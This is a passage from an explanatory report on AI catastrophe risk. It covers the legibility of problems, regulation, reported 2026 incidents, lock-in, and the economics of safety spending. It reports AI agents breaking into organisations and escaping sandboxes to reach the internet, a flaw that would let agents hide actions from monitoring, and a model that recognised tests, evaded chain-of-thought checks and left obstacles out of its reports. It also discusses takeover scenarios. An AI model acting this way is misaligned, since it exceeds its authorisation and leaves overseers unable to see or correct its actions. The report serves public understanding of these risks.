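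| Release the AI after six years regardless | 0% | 26% |

The extra researchers therefore do harm only if leaders are more than about 66% likely to wait. The threshold is based on invented numbers, but the same work can be harmful or very valuable depending on what leaders would have done without it.

Dai replied that his argument could be restated to cover only the problems that are likely to delay deployment. The logic stays the same, but the warning applies to less work. He had written the post partly because he was uncomfortable hearing that Joe Carlsmith was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. A commenter answered that Carlsmith would be improving the model spec, a document describing how Anthropic's models should behave, and that Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor one. If so, improving the spec would make the models better without leading Anthropic to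 release them sooner.

Work on legible problems may also be necessary for solving less legible ones. Dai attributes this view to Paul Christiano, who thought that aligning current models could build the knowledge and skills needed to align much more capable ones. Dai asks in response whether some problems are even less legible than aligning those later models, and so safer and more valuable to work on. But if a less legible problem can't be solved until a legible one is, somebody still has to solve the legible one.

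Research on a legible problem might also delay an AI instead of hastening it, if the research shows that the problem is harder than leaders thought. One commenter suggested that if attacks on AI safeguards keep succeeding and attempts to strengthen them keep failing, the results support a more cautious policy.

Problems may also be legible because they matter most. If so, and if leaders would deploy AI without waiting for those problems to be solved, Dai's advice would move scarce researchers from urgent problems to obscure ones. One commenter thought the best time to work on a danger was just before AI became capable of causing it, when researchers could run experiments on it. By then the danger would probably be legible too.

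The long acceptance of slavery suggests that a moral problem's legibility is an unreliable guide to its importance. Leaders' indifference is therefore weak evidence that a problem is trivial, though this history doesn't show that any particular item on Dai's list is important.

Much of the disagreement is about which problems will become obvious on their own. Many researchers who work on aligning practical systems expect AI's faults to become apparent as it grows more capable, so they prepare solutions for when leaders want them. Dai doubts that philosophical problems will become apparent in this way. Gradual disempowerment falls somewhere in between, since some readers of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues found the danger obvious, while others thought it would hardly matter once researchers had solved alignment.

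Dai doubts that anyone can make his whole list legible to the people who need to understand it. He has some hope for future AI advisers, if they are good enough at philosophy. He also suggests convincing leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see, so that they don't base major decisions only on the visible ones. This could be useful, but there might always be another hidden problem, so leaders would still need a way to decide when the remaining risk was low enough.

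### Can regulators learn by trial and error?

Christiano's *What failure looks like* describes AI systems pursuing measurable targets until human reasoning stops affecting events. Many of the failures in this scenario would be visible, so people might correct them one by one. A critic argued on these grounds that the scenario has less than a 0.1% chance of causing an existential catastrophe.

The critic assumes that no single AI system could take over. If one could, it would probably do so before the slower failure had time to develop. Each system would run only a small part of the world, probably less than 1%. An American advertising company and the Chinese military would give their systems different goals, so the systems would often work against each other. Companies and governments would also introduce their systems years apart and learn from each failure.

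For example, if a company run by AI used up too much oxygen, the public would protest, victims would sue and politicians would regulate it. Newspapers might also use AI, but the company's AI would still be a good story for the newspapers' AI to report. The critic therefore recommends ordinary regulation based on the job an AI does. An AI that replaced an office worker might need few rules, whereas governments might forbid AI from serving as head of state.

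The argument also relies on a demanding definition of existential catastrophe, which has to be permanent. The critic argues that a breakdown of modern technology wouldn't kill isolated peoples in the Amazon, who don't depend on it, and that humanity recovered from the fall of the Roman Empire in about a thousand years.

The critic didn't calculate the 0.1%, but a simple example shows how independence could produce a figure that low. Suppose people lose control only if AI captures five institutions: the media, the courts, the regulators, parliament and the army. If each has a 25% chance of capture and the chances are independent, the chance that AI captures all five is 0.25<sup>5</sup>, or about 0.1%. If all five use the same AI model, a fault in it could make them all fail together, and the chance that AI captures all five would then be 25%.

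One commenter replied that the oxygen example works only early on. Later, people may have lost effective control of the media and government. AI systems would then negotiate with one another over how much oxygen to leave, and human complaints would matter only if some of the systems cared about them. Another commenter expected the systems to cooperate even if their goals differed, because developers would train them to do so and they could gain from trade.

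The critic answered that people would recognise the danger long before they lost control, and would then ban the riskiest uses. The critic cited a survey in which about 19% of the public already knew that AI might threaten human existence. Dutch secondary schools had banned smartphones during lessons, which showed that people could restrict a technology when they wanted to. A sceptic countered that people have noticed that social media algorithms polarise society but have done little about it. The critic took the lack of a ban to mean that society considers social media worth having, but it could equally mean that the companies that profit from it have resisted regulation.

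Another commenter put the chance that the scenario would cause human extinction at about 90%, because humans nearly wiped out chimpanzees without planning to. The 0.1% and 90% estimates differ partly because they assume different scenarios. After reading the replies, the critic realised that other people imagined far more capable systems in far more powerful positions. The critic still thought the chance was small but was less confident in setting an upper limit. Christiano expected a takeover soon after the slow stage, so the 0.1% estimate is for a milder scenario than his.

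### The incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI systems from several companies broke into computers without permission. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists the main cases. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, an AI company. Anthropic then reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its Claude models had broken into three organisations. Meta and Google also reported break-ins by their own AI systems. In all four cases, the break-ins happened during tests.

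Even this concrete harm wasn't always easy to notice or trace. Hugging Face detected the intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own AI was responsible. Google disclosed its May break-ins in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*. When AI agents tried to hack a Canadian government website, Transluce, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that the methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but couldn't confidently attribute the attempts to OpenAI. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring.

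The similar failures at four competing companies also make it harder to assume that AI systems will fail independently. The companies built similar systems and ran similar tests.

OpenAI responded by pausing some of its AI training in August, according to ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026). A second pause began in September. OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing unexpected behaviour by its agents on government websites, according to Condon's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026). OpenAI later attributed the second pause to a different cause, a research model that had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet.

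The second pause lasted 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Prompted by a visible failure, OpenAI used the pause to have teams of AI agents try to escape from their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown software flaws and ways to reach the internet, which the company fixed before resuming training on October 1.

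In late September, OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) quotes the company as saying the model wasn't good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what it had done. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, less than two months later.

Anthropic said in an August post that it had paused some of its riskier training for several weeks after its own incidents. In February, before any of these incidents became public, it had dropped a pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, as Semafor reported at the time. The pledge could in principle have required a pause before a danger had harmed anyone. Without it, a pause depends on what the company's leaders notice and how seriously they take it.

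### How governments responded

Politicians also reacted quickly, but had passed no federal law in response by early December. Two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, two members of Congress introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the US government order companies to slow or shut down their most powerful AI systems. The bill was still in committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It covers only systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "structured testing". The attack on Hugging Face, which prompted the bill, began inside a test of an unreleased model, so the bill might not have covered it.

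Other proposals would make developers liable for attacks by their agents, as Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reported in October. Lawmakers were responding to more than past harm. Senators from both parties were negotiating a safety bill prompted largely by a worried Anthropic researcher's resignation, according to people with knowledge of the talks cited in LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*.

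President Donald Trump opposed new limits and told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* reports that in September he and the heads of leading AI companies signed an accord that relied mainly on voluntary measures such as audits.

Even when most of the public is worried about AI and one party has a large majority in Congress, that party may lack the votes to act quickly. Four in five Americans favoured keeping AI safety rules even if they slowed development, and 67% thought AI was advancing too quickly, compared with 2% who thought it was too slow, according to *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (Wiblin). In November's elections, the Democrats won 56 of the 100 Senate seats and at least 259 seats in the House of Representatives, according to *November 2026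 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Overriding a presidential veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so the Democrats would need support from at least 11 Republican senators and up to 31 Republican representatives.

The election also showed that it is much easier to act on a local, familiar harm. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Data centres use large amounts of electricity and water, and people can see the buildings. In one exit poll, 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but we can't tell from that answer how many were worried about losing control of AI and how many about a nearby data centre.

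### Did any halt follow a less visible danger?

The pauses at OpenAI followed unauthorised actions that anyone could understand. GPT-6.1 Astra is a partial exception, because OpenAI held it back before its public release, but the fault in it was closely related to the ones already in the news.

The problems with GPT-6.2 Astra were less obvious, and OpenAI released it. OpenAI's safety report, quoted in the blogger thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, found that the model showed more signs than GPT-6 Astra of recognising when it was being tested. In some tests it was also better at evading checks on its chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces while working. It more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. These problems make later misbehaviour harder to see, and so harder to correct.

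OpenAI published the findings, said it was investigating the omissions and built a central system that can monitor and stop its models' tasks, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). The model also did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. OpenAI may have understood these dangers and judged them acceptable. If so, the release is evidence more about its tolerance for risk than about how legible the dangers were.

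Anthropic is the best example of a company that stopped without first having an accident. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said no specific incident had caused the delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The company wanted more time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it.

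However, AI companies already knew about both aims, and the decision came after months of incidents and public pressure. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* also points out that outsiders can't check the original schedule and that Anthropic released new products on time. It still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic had mentioned one in its October share prospectus, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

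A smaller measure comes closer to addressing a danger before it causes visible harm. After training a more advanced model, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. The aim is to prevent AI from speeding up its own development without human supervision. Amodei wants a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days, but presents Anthropic's own measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, partly because AI was helping with the work.

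None of these halts was a response to gradual disempowerment, a possible coup or the moral status of digital minds. Amodei even cited the danger of authoritarian states building AI first as a reason not to stop development altogether. But pausing a training run is a natural response to a faulty model, and it wouldn't stop a president from buying obedient drones, for instance. The lack of pauses over these other dangers is therefore weak evidence that people haven't noticed them. Laws and political oversight would be more relevant, and there are early signs of interest in them. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats and outside groups want the new Congress to examine how federal agencies use AI for surveillance.

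## Would a bad outcome last?

People who miss a danger may still be able to repair the damage. A dictatorship that lasts as long as civilisation could ruin most of the future, while one that falls after thirty years does far less harm. Longtermists therefore care a great deal about which losses later generations could undo. Every past empire eventually fell or changed, so the claim that a bad regime could last forever rests on reasoning about technology that doesn't exist yet.

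### Why bad regimes used to end

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), a report from the research organisation Forethought, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman examine why governments have failed to last. Outsiders destroyed some of them. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" ended after 12 years because Germany lost a war, and the Aztec empire fell to Spanish invaders and their local allies after about a century. Outsiders can also weaken a government without invading. Finnveden and colleagues cite Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet party members lost faith in communism because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.

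Other regimes changed when their rulers died and the successors wanted something different. Caplan considers this by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. New technology also spread new ideas, as when the printing press helped Protestantism grow. Some governments fell to rebellions, often because their own soldiers joined in or stood aside.

Moral errors have also ended under pressure. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill point out that many countries abolished slavery because Britain pressed them to, and that oppressed groups won rights by protesting and going on strike. They add that such pressure may not correct future errors, because chickens can't go on strike and a company could design digital minds that never complain.

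### How AI could remove each cause

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill describes how a dominant world power might preserve a constitution indefinitely. It would first train an AGI to understand the constitution and to aim to enforce it. It would then build every military and police robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from making robots that didn't. It would keep copies of the AGI in many places, so no single attack could destroy them all, and periodically start up the original to check whether the working copies had changed. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton, instead of the Supreme Court, to interpret the US Constitution.

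The scheme needs near-perfect copies, which computers can make by correcting errors. Suppose a government stores every digit of the AGI three times, and each copy of a digit has a 1% chance of damage. A majority vote among the copies gives the wrong digit only if at least two of them fail, which happens about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, the chance falls to about 0.001%. This assumes that the copies fail independently. A meteorite could destroy every copy in one building, so the government would have to spread them around the world and replace any that it lost.

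Error correction doesn't prevent an AGI from changing its goals as it learns. An AI judge has to learn about situations its makers never imagined, and its values might shift as a result even if the hardware works perfectly. Finnveden and colleagues suggest resetting systems often to an earlier, tested state and having less experienced copies supervise the others. A very cautious government could also ban philosophy or stop technological progress. They are less certain about preventing drift than about copying because they can't rule out every source of drift, though they know of no convincing objection to total stability.

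All this requires a government to align its AI reliably, and the break-ins of 2026 show that leading companies can't yet do so. Finnveden and colleagues think a dominant government would have an easier problem, because it would need only human-level AI and, without serious rivals, could spend years testing each system. If nobody solves even this easier problem, they expect misaligned AI to end up in charge rather than ordinary politics to return.

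A government could prevent rebellion by using reliable AI to replace the soldiers and officials who might desert it. It might also assign an AI to watch each person. Finnveden and colleagues estimated that renting hardware with roughly the computing power of a human brain cost about $10 an hour at 2022 prices, and they expected the price to fall.

Rulers might also stop dying. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind onto computers in the 1950s, then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might achieve something similar by preventing ageing. Even a ruler who chose to die could pass on his values exactly by designing the AI systems, and perhaps the people, that came after him. MacAskill expects the subjects of such a dictatorship to support it sincerely because someone would have designed them to.

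A democracy could make its moral errors permanent in the same way. If each generation designs the next to share its beliefs, nobody grows up to question them. People might also permanently alter their own minds. A religious zealot, for example, could choose to become unable to doubt his faith.

Ageing may matter less than these examples suggest. Finnveden and colleagues cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, who found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if nobody aged. Immortality would therefore do little to prolong the rule of a dictator who was still vulnerable to coups, revolts and wars.

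### Competitors and control of space

A world government would have no foreign competitors. One country or company might also outgrow the rest without fighting them. According to Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, the solar system offers roughly a billion times as much energy as the sunlight that reaches Earth, so whoever seized it first could turn a brief technological lead into a permanent one.

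If several powers survived, each might still keep its territory forever. MacAskill thinks it more likely than not that star systems are easier to defend than to conquer. An attacker would have to send its forces across many light-years, probably in full view, towards targets whose positions it knew only from years before. The defender could move those targets at random and surround its system with dust, which would endanger ships travelling close to the speed of light because hitting even a single proton at that speed causes a powerful explosion.

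The first settlers could then hold whatever they claimed. MacAskill calculates that a few minutes or hours of the Sun's energy output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Settlement could therefore begin soon after AI speeds up technological progress, before people have thought carefully about how to divide the stars. He adds that secure borders alone wouldn't lock in the future, because ideas can spread between owners who never fight.

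New inventions would eventually stop upsetting governments as well. At technological maturity, there would be hardly anything important left to invent.

### How temporary power could become permanent

A government would not need all these technologies at the start. MacAskill describes leaders who can expect to stay in power for ten years and use that time to secure the next twenty, then the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." Whether such a government lasts forever still depends on how fast its risk of falling declines.

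The table shows three invented cases. In the second and third, each period is twice as long as the one before.

| Risk that the government falls | Chance that it lasts about ten million years | Chance that it lasts forever |
|---|---|---|
| 10% in every decade | Almost zero | Zero |
| 10% in the first 10 years, 10% in the next 20, 10% in the next 40, and so on | 12% | Zero |
| 10% in the first 10 years, 5% in the next 20, 2.5% in the next 40, and so on | 81% | 81% |

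In the second case, the yearly risk halves each time leaders double their expected time in office. Their government could last an extremely long time, but it is still certain to fall eventually. The chance of surviving forever is e<sup>−H</sup>, where H is the sum of the risks over time. This chance stays above zero only if H approaches a finite limit, which, as MacAskill notes, requires the yearly risk to fall faster than one divided by the time elapsed.

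### The case that effects fade

Many people doubt that anyone alive today can shape the far future on purpose, because the effects of what we do may "wash out." Suppose a reform makes every year better by one unit but has a 1% chance each year of being undone. Its expected benefit is about 100 units, whether civilisation lasts ten thousand years or a billion, and almost all of that benefit comes in the first few centuries.

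Christian Tarsney evaluates an objection of this kind in *The epistemic challenge to longtermism* (2023). According to a summary from the Global Priorities Institute, he concludes that longtermism withstands the objection on some plausible worldviews but less clearly on others. In *Formalising the "washing out hypothesis"*, Webb (2021) models an altruist whose information gets less reliable the further ahead she predicts. If reliability falls quickly enough, she should choose mainly by near-term results.

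History supports these doubts. Rulers have long wanted lasting control and have killed enormous numbers of people to get it. Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and their religion had vanished from Europe by 1350. Yet the Protestant Reformation began less than two centuries later, which suggests that a ruler who destroys every known rival can still lose to one that emerges later.

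AI could make this problem worse. The tools for permanent rule would arrive during what might be the fastest upheaval in history. Finnveden and colleagues themselves expect AGI to speed up the processes that cause wars and shifts in power. A dictator secure against this year's weapons might face different ones next year, and new ideologies could spread just as quickly. Centralising power would also create a new weakness, because a single flaw in identical AI guards could let an attacker disable all of them. Finnveden and colleagues name cybersecurity as their main uncertainty about how much control a dominant government would need.

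They also argue only that extreme stability is feasible, and accept that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they couldn't later change. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (2025), the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho takes seriously the idea that AGI could break democratic institutions, but calls it a "tail risk," meaning an extreme and unlikely outcome.

MacAskill replies that past upheaval is weak evidence about what happens once its causes disappear. A roulette ball moves unpredictably while the wheel spins, then settles in one slot. Rapid change would also give leaders a reason to seek stability, since they might need widespread surveillance just to survive the next few years. Once they had built it, keeping it for another century would cost little. Finnveden and colleagues add that if society has some fixed chance each year of entering a state it can't leave,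 it will almost certainly enter one eventually. This is a good argument that something will become permanent one day, but not that it will happen soon or be bad.

A small chance of a permanent effect can matter more than all the temporary effects. If the reform in the example had a 0.1% chance of becoming permanent and civilisation lasted a million years, that chance would add 1,000 units of expected benefit, ten times the original benefit. But if the reform were equally likely to lock in something just as harmful, the two possibilities would cancel out. Longtermists therefore need to predict whether a lasting effect would be good or bad, as well as show that effects can last.

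This is the hardest part of the objection to answer. MacAskill suggests that the founders of the United States might succeed in shaping the far future if their country wins the race to superintelligence and builds AI institutions on their liberal values. But the founders could not have planned for this, because they knew nothing about AI. People today are in a better position if the decisive events are only decades away. For example, they can see that a sadistic immortal dictator would be a bad start without forecasting the next million years.

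MacAskill expects events this century to remove about a third of the variance in the future's value, meaning the spread of its possible values. He attributes most of that third to causes other than extinction or AI disempowering humanity. The figure is a judgement, and it would leave about two-thirds of the variance for later centuries.

### Would reflection and trade repair a poor start?

A society that begins badly may still turn out well if people remain free to change their minds. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill ask whether people would find the best futures by looking for them.

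They doubt that most people would come to agree on what the best future is, even with superintelligent advisers. Today's agreement about the value of health and wealth is weak evidence that they would, because people have done very little moral reflection. With more reflection their views could diverge, just as two people who set off from the same spot are still close together after ten metres but could be very far apart after a hundred miles.

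Moorhouse and MacAskill also suggest that if there are objective moral truths, they may seem so strange that people who learn them won't want to act on them. If there are none, nothing would lead people who start with different views to agree. Great wealth might not make people much more altruistic. Billionaires own about $16 trillion, which would earn $800 billion a year at a 5% return, but they give away only about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that.

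Moorhouse and MacAskill are more hopeful about moral trade, in which people with different values each give up something they care about less for something they care about more. Suppose most people want a common-sense utopia, while a small minority wants as much happiness as possible. The majority could take the Milky Way and the minority every other reachable galaxy, and both groups would get nearly everything they wanted. If a society mistreated its digital minds, the few people who cared about them could pay the others to treat those minds better.

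This could correct a serious error without persuading most voters that it was one, but it depends on several conditions:

- **Somebody has to hold the right values.** This is less likely if only a few people have power.
- **The options have to remain open.** An early decision might already have given away the resources, or a majority might ban the very thing that a minority values most.
- **The groups have to want different things.** If two groups both want as many galaxies as possible for incompatible purposes, neither can gain much by trading.
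- **Nobody can profit from threats.** Someone who didn't care about animals could threaten to torture them unless an animal lover paid up. If people carried out enough threats of this kind, the future could be worse than extinction.

Some readers of their drafts thought that even a dictator would eventually work out what was best and do it. MacAskill answers that a dictator never has to listen to anyone who disagrees with him, and that people who seize absolute power are more likely than average to be sadists or psychopaths. Reflection and trade would therefore work worst under a dictator, where they would be most needed.

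MacAskill once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. These arguments raised his estimate to nearly 10%, and after studying them more closely he settled on 5–10%. He expects reflection and trade to help a great deal but still leave most of the possible value unrealised. Nobody can test this estimate, and someone with an easygoing view of value would put it far higher.

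### Is extinction as permanent as it seems?

MacAskill argues that even the effects of human extinction might fade. People who think other effects fade often make an exception for extinction, because an extinct species can't recover. But the Earth should remain habitable for hundreds of millions of years. If humans died out but most other mammals survived, he thinks there is a more than 50% chance that another species would develop high intelligence and build a civilisation. If none did, he gives about a 50% chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe.

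If each kind of replacement had a 50% chance, the region would stay empty in only 25% of cases (0.5 × 0.5). If the replacements were as good as a human civilisation on average, preventing extinction would then be worth 75% less to the far future than it first appears. If each chance were 10% instead, the region would stay empty in 81% of cases, and the value would fall by only 19%.

Both of MacAskill's probabilities are guesses. Earth is the only planet where we know intelligent life evolved, and we can infer little from one case about how often that happens. MacAskill also warns that whatever killed every human might leave the planet less habitable for other species. Aliens might take a very long time to arrive, since Finnveden and colleagues report that the best models they know of predict the first sighting of another civilisation is billions of years away.

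In an AI takeover, by contrast, the AI systems would themselves replace humans and would probably keep aliens out, so the loss of human control might be permanent. Whether that is bad for the far future depends on how an AI civilisation would compare with a human one.

MacAskill uses this to challenge longtermists who think only preventing extinction has predictable lasting effects. If they can't judge which surviving civilisations would be better, they have no long-term reason to prevent an AI takeover. If they can judge that a human future would be better than an AI one, they can't simply assume that comparing a future led by the United States with one led by China is hopeless. They could answer that all human futures resemble one another far more than they resemble an AI future, but this answer is weak if human futures vary as much in value as Moorhouse and MacAskill argue.

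### How reversible is each outcome?

Whether most of the six outcomes would last depends on how early people act. The table separates guesses from arguments about how each outcome might be reversed.

| Outcome | How reversible is it? | What researchers argue | What remains a guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass death through misuse of AI | Largely, if enough people survive | Survivors could rebuild, as Europe recovered from the fall of Rome | How many survivors it would take, and whether another species would replace humans if nobody survived |
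| AI takeover with human extinction | Hardly at all | AI systems could copy themselves exactly and would probably keep aliens out | Whether the systems' goals would drift, and how good their civilisation would be |
| AI takeover with human survivors | Only if the AI systems allow it | Survivors without armies or factories could not retake control | Whether AI systems would ever return any power |
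| Gradual disempowerment | Early on, but less and less | People lose bargaining power as institutions stop needing them | When it would become too late |
| Power concentration | Yes, until the ruler removes the usual causes of collapse | AI could prevent rebellion, succession crises and foreign competition | Whether a ruler could secure all of this before someone overthrew him |
| Human-led future of low value | Yes, while people stay free and power stays widely shared | Reflection and moral trade could correct some errors | How much they would correct, and whether they would do so before settlers claimed the stars |

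## Who gains from preventing each outcome?

Even an irreversible loss may attract little effort to prevent it if the people with money and power have no reason to act. A president would lose as much as anyone from a pandemic that killed everyone, but might gain a great deal from a permanent dictatorship. Most of the evidence on these incentives comes from economic models. The models are most useful for outcomes that kill people, because economists have long put a price on small risks of death but have no comparable price for a loss of freedom or a wasted future.

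### Winners and losers

The table lists the likely losers and winners from each outcome, judging by the scenarios described so far.

| Outcome | Who loses? | Who might gain? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass death through misuse of AI | Nearly everyone alive, and future people if the survivors never recover | Almost nobody, except attackers who want mass death |
| AI takeover with human extinction | Everyone alive, including rulers and AI developers, and all future humans | The AI systems, if they have interests |
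| AI takeover with human survivors | Rulers and developers, who lose their power, and anyone the AI systems kill or mistreat | The AI systems, and perhaps humans they reward for helping |
| Gradual disempowerment | Workers first, then most citizens, and perhaps owners in the end | Owners, developers and customers in the early years |
| Power concentration | Everyone outside the ruling group, and their descendants | The ruler, close allies and perhaps the company that supplies the AI |
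| Human-led future of low value | Future people and digital minds whose lives could have been much better | People who benefit from cheap digital labour, and the first settlers in space |

Alignment research has an unusual advantage because an AI takeover would threaten the people who could fund the research. Even a would-be dictator needs AI that obeys him. Work on preventing coups is in a worse position because some of the people who could fund it or pass the necessary laws might one day stage a coup.

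Competition between companies is the obstacle to preventing gradual disempowerment. Owners may have a selfish reason to support a law that binds everyone, but not to hold back alone.

Nobody knows whether AI systems have experiences or will have them in future. If they do, a takeover might benefit some of them, and safety measures that confine, alter or delete them might harm them. They could also be the main victims of a society that treats them as software. Neither they nor future people can vote, so both depend on others to protect their interests.

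### What is a small reduction in risk worth?

US government agencies value a "statistical life" at about $10 million. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of dying, they would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death. This isn't the amount that someone would accept in exchange for certain death.

About 340 million people live in the United States. A policy that lowered the chance of a catastrophe killing them all by 0.1 percentage points would prevent 340,000 expected deaths, worth $3.4 trillion at $10 million each. *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (Forethought, 2025), by William MacAskill and Philip Trammell, uses the same value of a life and gives the result as "over $1 trillion," which is correct but conservative.

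The $3.4 trillion comes to $10,000 for each American, or about 12% of annual GDP per person. It includes nothing for foreigners or anyone not yet born. MacAskill and Trammell don't expect Americans to spend this much, but they think the figure shows how strong demand for safety could become once people believe the danger is real.

Economists estimate the value of a statistical life largely from choices about small, separate risks, such as how much extra pay workers want for dangerous jobs. People might pay more than the calculation suggests to avoid a catastrophe that would also kill their children. They might pay less if the risk were large, because they can't spend more than they have.

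In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that governments should apply ordinary cost-benefit analysis to disasters that would kill at least five billion people. They start from Toby Ord's estimates that the next hundred years carry a 10% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI, a 3% chance of one from engineered pandemics and a 5% chance of a full-scale nuclear war. If these risks are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or about 83%.

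The remaining 17% equals about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Such a disaster would kill at least five billion of the world's nine billion people, so each American has about a 1% chance of dying in one over the next ten years. That is about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American. A programme that lowered the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point would be worth $340 billion to the country. Shulman and Thornley conclude that many measures available to governments would be worth more than they cost. They discuss better protective equipment, prototype vaccines and safer laboratories as measures against pandemics.

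Their 1% figure may be too high, because Ord's estimate for AI includes catastrophes that don't kill five billion people. If only half of the AI catastrophes were that deadly, each American's risk would fall to about 0.7%, which would still justify a lot of spending.

Shulman and Thornley prefer this argument to the longtermist one because they think the longtermist one "overshoots." In an example from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, the future contains an expected 100 trillion lives. Cutting the risk of extinction by one in a million would then save 100 million expected lives, so a government that cared equally about all of them would demand enormous sacrifices from its citizens for a tiny reduction in risk. Voters in a democracy are unlikely to support that, but they could accept cost-benefit analysis, which governments already use to decide on road safety and pollution rules.

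### How much would a selfish society spend on AI safety?

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones estimates how much a society should spend if it cares only about people already alive. His baseline assumptions are:

- AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone, and the danger arises once, after ten years.
- Spending can remove at most half of this risk.
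- Spending a whole year's gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything the economy produces in a year, would remove half of the removable part.
- An average American's remaining life is worth $10 million, or about 180 times what that person consumes in a year.

Under these assumptions, the society should spend 15.8% of its GDP on AI safety every year for ten years, which is about $4.6 trillion a year for the United States. The total is 1.58 years' worth of GDP. Since each year's worth of GDP spent halves the removable risk, that part falls from 0.5% to about 0.17%, and the whole risk falls from 1% to 0.67%.

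The amount seems less strange when compared with the response to Covid-19. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP in reduced economic activity to limit deaths from a disease with a mortality rate of about 0.3%. He accepts that 4% may not have been the right amount and that the pandemic was relatively short.

The next table changes one of his assumptions at a time.

| Change to the baseline | Share of GDP to spend each year |
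|---|---|
| No change | 15.8% |
| The risk is 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3% |
| The risk is 2% | 23.2% |
| Spending can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% |
| A year's GDP removes only a fifth of the removable part | 7.2% |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3% |
| Society also cares about future people equal in number to those alive now | 29.5% |

Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including a risk anywhere between 0% and 2%. The justified spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations but zero in a third, mostly because the risk was low and money did little to reduce it. In those cases, even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Under the baseline assumptions, no spending would be justified if the risk were 0.1% instead of 1%.

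The effectiveness of spending is the hardest of these assumptions to check, because nobody has seen what a trillion dollars of safety research would achieve. Money can't quickly produce thousands of experienced researchers, for instance. The model therefore supports a large increase in spending better than it supports any particular amount.

### Why does spending fall short?

Jones thinks society is very likely underinvesting in AI safety even from a selfish point of view. One reason is that whoever pays for safety gets only a small part of the benefit.

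Suppose an AI company could lower the risk of human extinction by 0.01 percentage points for $1 billion. If the company has 10,000 employees and owners, the reduction is worth $10 million to them and $340 billion to all Americans. A selfish company won't pay, although the benefit to the country is 340 times the cost. Countries have a weaker version of the same problem, since each would prefer the others to pay. Jones raises the possibility of taxing AI chips to fund safety research.

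Competition makes the problem worse. Shulman and Thornley warn that rival companies and countries may cut corners in a race to build AGI, and that the developer who most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead. Suppose launching a system has a 20% chance of causing disaster, and each of ten companies would launch it if it thought the risk was below 10%. If nine estimate the risk at 15% or more and the tenth estimates it at 8%, the tenth will launch the system and expose everyone to the 20% risk.

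In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder concludes that spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk, because selfish actors should accept riskier gambles than humanity as a whole should. For example, a company that would accept a 10% risk might hold back a system with a 30% risk. If a new technique lowered the risk to 9%, the company would launch, and the risk to humanity from that system would rise from zero to 9%.

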